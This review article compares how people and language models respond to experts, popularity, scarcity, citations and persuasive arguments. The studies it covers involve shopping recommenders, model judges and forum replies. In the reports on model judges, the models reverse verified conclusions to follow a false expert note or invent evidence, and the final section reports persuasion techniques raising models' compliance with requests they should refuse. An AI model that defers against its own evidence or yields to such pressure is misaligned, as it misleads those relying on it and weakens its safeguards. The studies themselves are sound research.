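Only a minority of these failures came from reduced effort. A panel of three models compared the judges' behaviour with and without the note. One panel member, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges. By the panel's classification, in 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge investigated about as thoroughly as it had without the note, reached the right conclusion and then adopted the expert's conclusion instead. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped searching too soon.

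For the Claude judges, reversals were also somewhat more common in longer investigations. Difficult cases take longer and may leave more room for doubt, so this pattern does not show that investigating causes deference.

A separate test with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge varied the note's source and wording. The judge had to mark which kinds of error a failed attempt contained, after being given a note claiming that particular errors were present. The note had the most influence when it came from a domain expert and the least when it came from an earlier model judge. "Definitely" had more influence than "likely", and "might" had the least. Firm wording can therefore make a model judge more likely to accept a claim, which the experiments on certainty phrases had left unresolved. Naming a source without making a claim had no more influence than irrelevant text of the same length.

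The notes also corrected some wrong verdicts. Each note contradicted the judge, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Across all the tasks, notes overturned 18% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. At those rates, its deference helps overall if more than about 38% of the notes that contradict it are right. But only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation, and in the rest the judge had no better reason for its new verdict. A judge that rechecked its work when a note disagreed, and then relied on what it found, could keep much of the benefit without reversing conclusions it had already confirmed.

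### How the rankings compare with people's

The experiments produced similar rankings in very different tasks:

| Reader and task | Most influence | Least influence | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People receiving a persuasive message | Credible source | Source with little credibility | Usually not |
| Models choosing between records | Government agency | Named person or social media user | No, the facts are invented |
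| Models answering medical questions | Board-certified physician | Medical student | Yes |
| Model judges comparing texts | Expert | Unknown source | No |
| Model judges checking completed tasks | Domain expert | Earlier model judge | Yes |

Schuster and colleagues assume that models learn human views of credibility from their training data. The rankings fit that assumption, but they would also fit a model that had learned which sources tend to be right. These two explanations are easiest to tell apart where people's views of credibility have little to do with accuracy. Research cited by Schuster and colleagues found that people give more credibility to men and to holders of academic titles. The models did not simply copy this pattern, since most of them slightly favoured women and titles had little effect.

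Models do not always favour humans over machines. The judges preferred texts labelled as human. But when Schuster and colleagues attributed one record to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant", the smaller models tended to follow the assistant and the larger ones the user, except for the Gemma models, which followed the user at every size.

The Claude judges differed most clearly from people in how they used other information. Among people with no earlier opinion, knowledge reduced the effect of the source but did not remove it. The Claude judges often drew the right conclusion from decisive evidence and still followed the expert. The two findings come from different kinds of task, since people in the persuasion experiments mostly gave opinions that no one could check. Nobody has given human reviewers the same completed tasks, tools and false note, so it is unknown how many of them would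 also follow the expert.

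## Popularity and scarcity claims

Sellers often say that a product is popular or about to sell out, and language models that recommend products respond very differently to the two claims. A bold popularity claim can make a model recommend headphones that cost a fifth more than an equivalent pair, while "only a few left in stock" has almost no effect and makes some models less likely to recommend the product. People fairly reliably follow a group that is in the room with them, but printed claims about what others do influence them less consistently.

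### A room full of wrong answers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked 123 participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in each participant's group was working for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The participants gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications.

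Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each in a group with five confederates. The error rate was 33% when the group was wrong and close to zero when it was right. Participants who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer were still wrong 25% of the time. The groups also influenced political opinions. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

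A group can influence someone because its answers are evidence about what is true (informational influence) or because the person wants to fit in (normative influence). If people conform less when they are paid for correct answers, some of them probably knew the right answer and were going along to fit in. Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which payment roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. Someone who badly wants to be right but can't work out the answer alone has good reason to rely on other people. That experiment had only 90 participants, though, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results.

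A more direct test lets some people answer in private, where there is less pressure to conform. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out two weaknesses in the usual version of this test. That version compares different groups of people, and answering in private while everyone else answers aloud may affect participants in other ways.

### The hotel towel experiments

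"Chosen by 10,000 customers" exerts less direct pressure than Asch's groups did, because none of those customers is watching. Cards that ask hotel guests to reuse their towels are a closer comparison. Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, describe the original experiments by Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius. In the first, 35.1% of guests reused a towel after a standard environmental appeal, compared with 44.1% when the card said that almost 75% of guests reused theirs, an odds ratio of about 1.5. In the second, the rate was 37.2% with the standard appeal and 49.3% with a card that referred to earlier guests in the same room.

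Later results were weaker. Schultz and colleagues found that only stating what other guests did had no effect, despite almost 400 observations for each message. The message worked only when the card added that guests thought saving energy was important. In Austria and Switzerland, Reese and colleagues found that such messages had no overall advantage over the standard appeal.

Bohner and Schlüter ran two more experiments in Germany. In the larger one, with 724 observations, 81.9% of guests reused a towel after reading that 75% of others did, compared with 83.7% after the standard appeal. Mentioning guests who had stayed in the same room now lowered reuse, to 78.0% compared with 85.6% when the message mentioned hotel guests in general. Reuse was already so common that a better message had less room to increase it. But the 75% figure should have been news to many guests, since 64 people in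 a pilot survey guessed on average that 46% of hotel guests reuse towels.

*Hotels re-explored* treats a popularity claim as a shortcut. If most guests find 20°C comfortable, a new guest can set the air conditioning to 20°C without trying other temperatures. The shortcut is less useful for reusing towels, because guests already know how to do that and only have to decide whether to bother. A shopper choosing between unfamiliar headphones is more like the guest setting the temperature.

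### People and models in the same shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 30 people and 17 language models the same 50 pairs of products from an online shop. In some trials, one product had an extra sentence below its title. Two of the ten sentences used were scarcity cues: "limited edition" and an offer available only for the next hour. The others mentioned experts, popularity, special offers or drawbacks such as a ban on returns.

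The sentences shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points, about as much as a lower price did (9.4 points). This controlled measurement of human shoppers pools scarcity with the other cues, so scarcity alone could have had a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

The models' responses were often three to ten times as large as people's, and some exceeded 90 points. Those comparisons include responses to price and star ratings, which a good shopping assistant should take into account. They may also overstate how much more weight the models gave the cues. People choosing between two similar products are inconsistent, but a model gives nearly the same answer every time when its randomness is set low, as the researchers did where they could. Even a slight preference can then raise how often it picks a product from 50% to almost 100%.

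### Putting a price on a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, get around this problem by making the cue compete with money. Their method, price-equivalent auditing, works as follows:

1. Take two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications.
2. Add one sentence to the description of one of them.
3. Ask the model 24 times which product it would recommend, giving each product the sentence equally often and listing the product with the sentence first half the time.
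4. Raise the price of the product with the sentence in steps, up to 26%, and ask again at each step.
5. Find the premium at which the model picks that product half the time.

That premium is the cue's price equivalent. Suppose a model picks the product 60% of the time at a premium of 12% and 30% of the time at 18%. A straight line between the two points crosses 50% at

12 + (60 − 50) / (60 − 30) × (18 − 12) = 14%

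Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of sentences on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. These are the results for headphones, with the percentages converted to dollars on a $100 pair:

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | $21.40 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | $19.80 |
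| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | $12.90 |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | $2.00 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | $1.60 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | $1.30 |
| "A popular choice." | 67% | $0.70 |

GPT-4o was about as likely to recommend headphones with the strongest popularity claim at $121.40 as matching ones at $100. The weaker popularity claims were worth almost nothing. The jump from $1.30 to $12.90 may come from the larger number or the word "best-selling", since both changed at once.

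The length of the added text explains little of this. The claim worth $12.90 was still worth $10.60 when the other product had an equally long sentence about an identification code. The earlier experiments with physicians and professors left open how much the relevance of a title matters. It mattered a great deal when GPT-4o chose a coffee machine. "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6% of the price, while "recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9%.

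### Why choice rates hide the differences

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with a printed serial number 99% of the time. It had no other reason to prefer either pair, so a trivial detail was enough to break the tie. The choice rate shows how reliably a cue breaks a tie, but it can't show how much stronger one cue is than another because it can't exceed 100%. The serial number and the claim about 100,000 customers look equally persuasive at equal prices, and the difference between them appears only when the prices differ.

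Choice rates can rank two cues in the wrong order. In another test, one product had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other had the equivalent "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the first product 72% of the time, less often than it chose the scarce product in the scarcity test. Yet the positive wording was worth $22.30, about fourteen times as much as scarcity.

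Some of these premiums are hard to defend as good advice. A best-seller may be better than its rivals, but the two products had the same star rating from the same number of buyers (4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings in the published example). Buyers of the best-seller were no happier, so its popularity gave a customer little reason to pay $21.40 more. An expert's opinion could add information missing from the ratings, such as a measurement of sound quality.

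The exact dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking. Each result comes from only six pairs of headphones, though six pairs of coffee machines gave similar values. For the claim about 10,000 customers, values ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the pairs of headphones, and rewording the question to the model moved the average by several points. Buecheler and colleagues treat anything below 3% as too small to measure well, so the difference between scarcity and the serial number is not meaningful. They also tested only one scarcity sentence in this comparison. They had no human participants, so it is unknown what any of these sentences would be worth to a person choosing between the same headphones.

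### The same sentences with other models

GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the results for others matter:

| Model | Strongest popularity claim | Expert recommendation | Scarcity | Chose the scarce product at equal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $21.40 | $19.80 | $1.60 | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | $14.00 | $8.40 | $1.70 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $8.00 | $1.60 | $0 or less | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $8.70 | $4.00 | $0 | 50% |
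| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.10 | $14.00 | $0 | 50% |
| Nova Micro | Over $110 | $1.90 | $1.20 | 65% |

Scarcity was worth at most $1.70 to any of the six, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the scarce product. The other columns are harder to compare, because a price equivalent depends on two things:

price equivalent = pull of the cue / sensitivity to price

When price has little effect on a model's choices, even a weak cue has a large price equivalent. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%, so its price equivalent of over $110 doesn't show that best-seller claims sway it more than they sway the other models.

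Buecheler and colleagues again attribute Sonnet's low figure for experts to a strong response to price, but it seems more likely that the expert recommendation influenced Sonnet less than GPT-4o. Sonnet did choose the recommended product 75% of the time when prices were equal, which fits their explanation. But GPT-4o was just as sensitive to price in the same check. Both models chose the more expensive of two identical products only 1% of the time when the prices differed by 10%.

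### An unknown brand against a famous one

In the next experiment, the cue had to overcome an existing preference. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to choose between a well-known skincare product, such as a CeraVe moisturiser, and an invented brand with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. With no added wording, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. Chu and Hou then added different kinds of sales copy to its description:

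| Added copy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Average | Equivalent discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists and a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% | 15.3% |
| Popularity and satisfied users | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% | 7.4% |
| Comparison with dearer products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% | 1.3% |
| Warning of skin damage | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% | 0.9% |

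The percentages in the middle columns show how often the invented brand won. For the last column, Chu and Hou ran a separate test in which the invented brand had a lower price instead of sales copy, and found the discount that produced the same share of wins. Buecheler and colleagues found broadly the same order of experts, popularity and scarcity, and the two figures for scarcity are almost the same (1.3% and 1.6%). That similarity is probably partly luck, since the products, models and methods all differed.

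Chu and Hou conclude that models respond to wording that looks like evidence and largely ignore sales pressure. The copy supports a less surprising reading, that the models responded to claims about how well the product works and not just to surface cues. The copy about dermatologists cited a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants, and the popularity copy said that 92% of users had reported an improvement within four weeks. The scarcity copy said only that the product came in batches of 500 that often sold out within days. The researchers had invented the trial, but the models could not check that, and anyone who believed in it would have had a good reason to prefer the new brand.

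Stronger claims sometimes worked worse. A more extravagant version of the expert copy, with a Stanford laboratory and an industry award, lowered the invented brand's success with Claude Sonnet from 55% to 9% but raised it with GPT-4o mini from 69% to 93%. Adding the popularity copy to the original expert copy lowered Claude's figure to 21% and raised GPT-4o mini's to 91%. Buecheler and colleagues found no such interactions between cues, but they looked for them only in GPT-4o.

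The expert copy also became much less effective when all competitors used it. In lists of one famous brand and nine invented ones, the famous brand received 19.8% of recommendations when one rival had the copy and 93.8% when all nine did. A claim that every rival makes gives no reason to choose among them, and the models defaulted to the famous brand. In lists where at least one invented brand had the copy, invented brands without it received none of the 1,414 recommendations.

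### When scarcity puts a model off

Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, found a clearer negative effect of scarcity. They gave six models a list of ten products and a request such as "I'm looking for a coffee machine", let each model recommend as many as it liked, and repeated every test 100 times. When a marketing expert added a sentence saying that one coffee machine was the most popular choice, models recommended it 22 to 42 percentage points more often, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote descriptions of coffee machines and cameras to suggest scarcity, recommendations fell by 14 to 23 points in most tests.

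These averages overstate the typical effect because they include only products for which the change was statistically significant. Filandrianos and colleagues tested popularity and exclusivity claims on real Amazon listings, whose descriptions were longer and already full of sales language. The effects were smaller and applied to fewer products, but their directions were consistent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode switched on, popularity still helped and scarcity still hurt, although the scarcity result was significant for only one product.

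Low stock could be a sensible reason not to recommend something, because it may sell out before the customer can buy it. Or models may associate the phrase with pushy sellers. Neither explanation fits GPT-4o, which chose the scarce headphones 95% of the time when prices were equal. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) also found that models were divided over "Flash Sale ends soon", which combines a deadline with a discount.

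### Information or pressure?

A popularity claim could influence a model because the model treats it as evidence that a product is good, or because the model tends to go along with a majority. The product experiments mostly support the first explanation. No group was present to please, an irrelevant expert had almost no effect, and cues unrelated to quality had little effect. But if models treat the cues as evidence, they do it badly, as the $22.30 difference from rewording a return rate shows.

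Experiments modelled on Asch's test the second possibility more directly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), models first answered a question and then saw what a majority had answered. They sometimes switched to the majority's answer even when their own had been right. As the paper notes, a switch alone does not reveal the reason. Separating pressure from information requires varying conditions such as whether the answer is public and who will evaluate it. The paper concludes that models show normative conformity. Models have no reputation to protect, but fine-tuning rewards them for answers that people approve of, which could produce a similar habit.

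*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested conformed to some extent. The models moved readily towards an answer close to their own but hardly at all towards a distant one. The group's view seems to have influenced them more as information than as pressure, since it is most useful when the choice is close. Many of Asch's participants, by contrast, repeated answers that were plainly wrong. The comparison is loose because the people judged lines and the models chose words.

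The effect of group size suggests the opposite. Ten other participants had no more influence than five, and often had less. Suppose there are two possible answers and each participant is independently right 60% of the time. If five agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5⁵ to 1, or a probability of 88%. If ten agree, the probability is 98%. A model that used their answers as independent evidence should usually be more willing to follow ten. It might reasonably ignore the extra five if it suspected that participants were copying one another, but the experiments with repeated records suggest that models do not reliably make this adjustment.

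### What weak scarcity effects say about inheritance

On a simple account, models inherit human susceptibilities from human text, so whatever sways people should sway models too. Popularity and expert claims fit this account, but scarcity claims do not, if they work on people as well as marketers believe. Filandrianos and colleagues call their scarcity result surprising for this reason, and Buecheler and colleagues also contrast theirs with scarcity's known effect on shoppers. Both teams rely on the marketing literature for how people respond, and neither tested people on the same products. There is no discrepancy if "only a few left in stock" is worth just a dollar or two to people as well.

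If the difference is real, models may inherit some human susceptibilities and not others. People mention experts and satisfied customers when they write about why a product is good, and a model can learn those associations from text. Low stock is weak evidence of quality. It sways shoppers mainly because they don't want to miss out, but a model that recommends headphones to someone else would not miss out itself, so it may not feel the same urgency.

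GPT-4o chose the scarce headphones 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 19%, a gap that training text alone does not easily explain. Both models learned from very large amounts of human writing, which presumably included plenty of similar advertising. They differ in age, size and much else, but their developers also fine-tuned them differently, which could have made the same phrase count slightly in the headphones' favor for one model and against them for the other.

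## People and models judging the same arguments

People tend to follow a credible source and models tend to follow an expert's note, but the experiments used different texts and tasks, so the similar results could have different causes. Studies that gave people and models the same text provide better evidence. On forum arguments, models matched people's reactions only a little more often than chance. The findings on references seem to conflict, with some models ignoring references and others strongly preferring answers that have them.

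### Replies that changed someone's mind

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it and invite others to argue against it. Posters give a delta (Δ) to replies that change their minds. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) built 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 of these posts. Each pair contained two replies to the same post, one that earned a delta without further discussion and one that did not. Eight models, each playing the original poster, read every reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

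Half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that guessed would match the posters' decisions half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-5.5, the model closest to the posters, matched 58.9% of their decisions, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178. GPT-4o mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, or about 54% agreement.

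Neither model was good at telling which replies had changed the poster's mind, but they made different kinds of mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies, but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones. GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones.

People also disagree about what is persuasive, so a low kappa does not by itself show that models judge differently from people. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and chose the argument in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge. They made the same choice for 100 pairs, or 56%, which is a kappa of roughly 0.1. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) also found 56% agreement between people who compared arguments. A model matched the majority's choice 72% of the time, but a majority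 is easier to match than an individual because personal quirks partly cancel out.

Chen and colleagues compared each model with one person, the poster, whose values and history the model did not know. They did not ask other people to judge the same replies, so it is unclear whether a human stranger would have predicted the deltas better than GPT-5.5 did.

The models agreed with one another more than with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest value was slightly higher than the highest kappa between a model and the posters. This suggests that models share a way of judging arguments, but the agreement may also reflect the fact that all eight worked from the same text and instructions. Human strangers might also agree with one another more than with the poster.

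### What successful replies had in common

To find out which features went with success, Chen and colleagues fitted one regression to the posters' decisions and another to the decisions of all eight models. The odds ratios below, where 1 again means no effect, allow for the other features:

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.464 | 1.357 |
| Links | 1.156 | 1.111 |
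| Definitive wording, such as "certainly" | 1.067 | 1.014 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.059 (just short of significance) | 1.052 |
| Inclusive wording, such as "we" and "our" | 1.025 (not significant) | 0.899 |
| New content | 1.148 | 0.912 |

People and models agreed on the two strongest features, length and links. Most of the other effects are small. For a reply with a 50% chance of success, an odds ratio of 1.067 raises the chance to 51.6%, while the odds ratio for length, 1.464, raises it to 59.4%.

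Definitive wording was associated with success among people but not reliably among models. This does not establish that people and models differ, because nobody tested whether the figures for people (1.067) and models (1.014) differ. The measure also counts words such as "nothing" and "anyone", which do not always express certainty. In a larger regression with 40 features, the number of hedges did not reliably predict success with either people or models, although laboratory experiments show that some hedges make a speaker less persuasive.

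The paper's abstract lists formatting among the things that models favour, but the estimated effect of formatting was slightly higher for people. Only the models' result was statistically significant, and the regression for models used about eight times as many decisions.

People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to novelty, which Chen and colleagues measured by how little vocabulary a reply shared with the original post. People responded better to replies with more new vocabulary and models to replies with less, and both results were significant. Posters have usually heard the common objections to their opinions, so a new consideration is more likely to change their minds. A model reading the post for the first time may treat a reply that shares the post's vocabulary as more relevant.

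The evidence for the models' resistance to "we" is also fairly strong, since the effect remained in the larger regression. Such wording did not reliably help persuade people either, although it is supposed to build rapport.

Chen and colleagues also report that longer original posts made models much more resistant than people. Their data cannot support that comparison, because they selected one unsuccessful reply for every successful one, which makes the human success rate the same for long and short posts.

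These odds ratios don't show that any feature changed anyone's mind, because nobody edited the replies to test a feature's effect. Someone who adds a link has probably done more research than someone who doesn't, and that research may improve the whole argument, so deleting the link might make no difference. Pairing replies to the same post removes differences between topics and between posters, but it doesn't solve this problem.

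### Credibility and emotion

GPT-5.1, a language model, also labelled each reply for the classical appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Credibility here covers personal experience and professional expertise as well as references to authorities, so the label is broader than an authority marker.

Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7% of posters but 24.3% of models on average. Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give less weight to emotion and more to credibility than people do.

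The result for emotion rests on only about 60 replies, but the 17-point gap is larger than chance would easily produce. The evidence on credibility is less direct. Credibility alone succeeded about equally often with people (30.8%) and models (29.7%), although only about 13 replies relied on it alone. Replies that combined it with other appeals succeeded more often with models than with people, but those replies may also be longer or better argued, and the success rates do not adjust for that.

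### Playing someone who changes their mind

Each model in this test received a stranger's post and instructions to answer as its author, so no opinion of the model's own was at stake. To see how much this role mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the test but asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster had changed their mind.

All eight models were harder to persuade in the second role. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had accepted 75% of the unsuccessful replies when playing the poster, but now accepted 17%. Its verdicts in the two roles matched for only 41% of replies, which is less often than its original verdicts had matched the posters'. Random variation explains little of this, because its verdicts were stable when the researchers repeated the original test.

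One possible reason is that the argument directly addresses a model playing the poster, and fine-tuning may have trained the model to agree with whoever it is talking to. Whatever the cause, the answer "my view has changed" came largely from the role. It does not show that the model would answer later questions on the topic differently. To test that, a researcher would have to ask the model about the topic before and after giving it the reply, without assigning it a position.

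### The same statement with one thing changed

Experiments can avoid the problems of the forum data by changing one thing in a text and giving both versions to people and models. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) did this with repetition in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*. They showed statements such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland" to 1,000 people and to a version of GPT-3 that simulated 1,000 participants. Participants first rated some statements for qualities such as interest, and later rated a partly overlapping set for truth.

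People rated statements they had seen before 0.26 points truer on a six-point scale, and GPT-3 rated them 0.54 points truer. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so GPT-3 may not have been more susceptible than people. Repetition did not raise either group's ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness, which makes the similarity between them more convincing than if all their ratings had risen. The parallel with human memory is loose. GPT-3 could not remember the first round, so its second prompt included a copy of the earlier statements and ratings.

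The second experiment used a mock news article about falling purchasing power, which earlier researchers had shown to 7,286 people in 15 countries. Blaming politicians for the problem raised agreement with the article by 0.08 points among people and 0.48 in GPT-3, on a seven-point scale. Blaming immigrants lowered agreement by 0.12 points among people and 0.93 in GPT-3. The drop had surprised the researchers who ran the human experiment, but GPT-3 reproduced it. Blame adds a claim to the article, so the experiment tests more than wording.

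People and language models responded in opposite ways when the supposed speaker changed. In an earlier experiment, 10,195 people in 24 countries rated obscure, profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. They found the scientist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gave the same statements to language models, which rated the spiritual leader higher. In one version of the test, a Qwen model and a Llama model gave the scientist the lowest possible score every time.

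According to the paper, the models responded to how well the speaker fitted the words. A spiritual leader was a credible source of New Age language but not of physics. GPT-4o similarly ignored audio experts who recommended a coffee machine. This is defensible, since a scientist who uses New Age language is speaking outside their field. The models ranked the two speakers in a different order from people, so they were not simply copying people's deference to scientists.

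### Models that ignored references

The experiments seem to disagree more about references than about any other authority marker. The main evidence that models ignore references comes from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* by Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), who collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer". A model read an extract from one page on each side and answered yes or no. An extract's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the same answer as the extract.

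Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the extracts. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident, technical or objective either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Making the text more relevant to the question raised the win rate. Even adding an opening line that said the text was about the question helped.

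This fits the forum result that models respond better to replies that share the post's vocabulary. But some of the relevance edits were more than superficial. One added a sentence that made the extract's answer obvious, and a reader who must answer yes or no can reasonably give more weight to a clear statement.

The edits for style also changed the content in one published example, where the "objective" version cut three paragraphs about landline telephones to one short paragraph and lost part of the argument. No people judged the same extracts, so the claim that people would have cared more about references rests on earlier research into how people assess websites.

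The experiment used models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Its result is best treated as historical, because newer models can respond strongly to references.

### Models that followed references

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on more than 220,000 prompts in which a claim came with a real citation, an invented one or none. Both real and invented citations raised the models' error rates, though less for legal claims than for others. The prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference.

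The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. This is surprising because a model that simply trusted citations should do better when one supports the truth. The invented citation may have confused the models, or they may have treated it as genuine, so the result is stronger evidence that citations disrupt answers than that they persuade models.

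Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, isolated the effect of references more cleanly. They gave three model judges pairs of answers to the same question, one plain and one with source titles and similar citation material. The judge could pick the better answer or call a tie. These are the shares of comparisons in which it picked the answer with citations:

| How the two answers differed | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
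|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the citations | 85.8% | 50.9% | 47.2% |
| The cited answer was also slightly vaguer | 50.5% | 10.0% | 24.5% |
| The cited answer also lacked a step in its support | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only in the citations, with strict instructions to ignore them | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers added filler instead of citations, the judges nearly always chose the shorter answer, so the extra length did not produce the preference. The supporting text never won without its source labels, but the labels without the full text won 58.8% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, 28.2% with Claude and 9.5% with DeepSeek.

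### Why the results differ

Other differences between the texts explain most of the conflict. In the first row of the table, the answers differ only in their citations, so the citations break the tie, much as a printed serial number did when GPT-4o chose between identical headphones. The preference vanishes when the cited answer has a real gap in its support. The web pages of Wan and colleagues also differed in their facts, their arguments and their closeness to the question, so a few added references were only a small part of what could sway the judge.

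How much references should count also depends on the task. A model deciding whether aspartame causes cancer needs the page's answer, and references help only indirectly. A judge choosing which answer is "better overall" may count references as part of the quality, since they make an answer easier to check. Preferring the answer with references is then not clearly a mistake, though it is one if the judge is supposed to grade correctness alone.

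Instructions can remove the preference, as the last row shows. The strict version told judges to call a tie whenever both final answers were equally correct, but the judges then also called most pairs a tie when the plain answer had better support. Wan and colleagues told their models to use only the information in the text, which may have made them less likely to credit a source they could not open.

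The age of the models is a weak explanation on present evidence. Nobody has run the aspartame test on current models, or the paired answers on models from 2023. The three judges in the table are all recent, yet they range from 47% to 86% in the first row. On 1,000 more natural pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 93.5% of the time and Claude 22.8%. Differences in training between developers may therefore matter as much as age.

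Two people read 200 of the natural pairs, and both judged the answers equivalent in 183 of them. GPT-5.5 looks far more susceptible than these readers, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the readers were asked about correctness and GPT-5.5 was asked which answer was better overall.

### Researchers and model judges reading the same references

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, come closer to that. They compared the choices of 102 researchers with those of four open-weight model judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Every answer had references. These are the changes in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation:

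| Feature of the answer | Researchers | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −12.8 to +1.4 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | 0.0 to +11.1 |

Researchers and models both preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, and the models did so more strongly. Neither group simply rewarded more citations. The models differed widely in how they treated extra citations. Skywork, which was trained specifically to compare answers, penalized them much more than people did, while two other models showed no reliable preference. These are again correlations, although the analysis controlled for length and the amount of unique content in each answer.

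In a smaller set of 169 pairs, researchers checked citations more carefully than the model judges did. Some answers had citation numbers with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. Researchers penalized these mismatches by about 10 points, while the model judges showed no comparable penalty. The mismatches were visible in the answers themselves, so the fact that only the researchers could open the sources does not explain the gap.

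The judges did react when Hou and colleagues damaged the reference lists. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6 to 20 points, while attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4. Every judge also penalized wrong past years more than future ones. A judge checking whether the references could be real should have penalized future years more, because they are impossible. Perhaps the past years made the sources look out of date and the future years made them look new.

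## How the susceptibility gets into a model

Language models follow experts and crowds somewhat as people do, which suggests, but doesn't show, that they learned this from people. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) makes the best-known claim of this kind. Across 126,000 conversations, human persuasion principles raised models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on requests they should refuse. Meincke and colleagues call this susceptibility "parahuman" because models respond to social influence as people do, although they have no human experience.

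Meincke and colleagues' explanation involves both stages of training. In the text that models learn from, people defer to experts, return favours and keep commitments, and models pick up these patterns along with the language. Human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers, which also trains models to give in to social pressure. But the researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, and their experiment couldn't establish this because it tested only finished models. It also can't show how closely models resemble people, because no human participants faced the same requests and the effect of each principle depended heavily on its wording.

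### Four explanations

A model could come to respond to a cue in several ways, and each predicts something different:

- Imitation: the model learned to continue text as people would, including how people react to experts and crowds. The susceptibility should then appear in pretraining, and the cues that sway people most should also sway models most, even where people are wrong.
- Inference: the model learned that some cues tend to accompany true claims. This should also appear in pretraining, but the response should follow the cue's evidential value, so an expert on the subject should count for more than an expert on something else.
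- Ratings: human raters preferred confident or agreeable answers, and fine-tuning passed the preference on. The effect should be weak in base models, which have been through pretraining only, and the ratings themselves should show the preference.
- Artefact: the test produces the effect. It should disappear when the researcher changes the format of the prompt or the order of the options.

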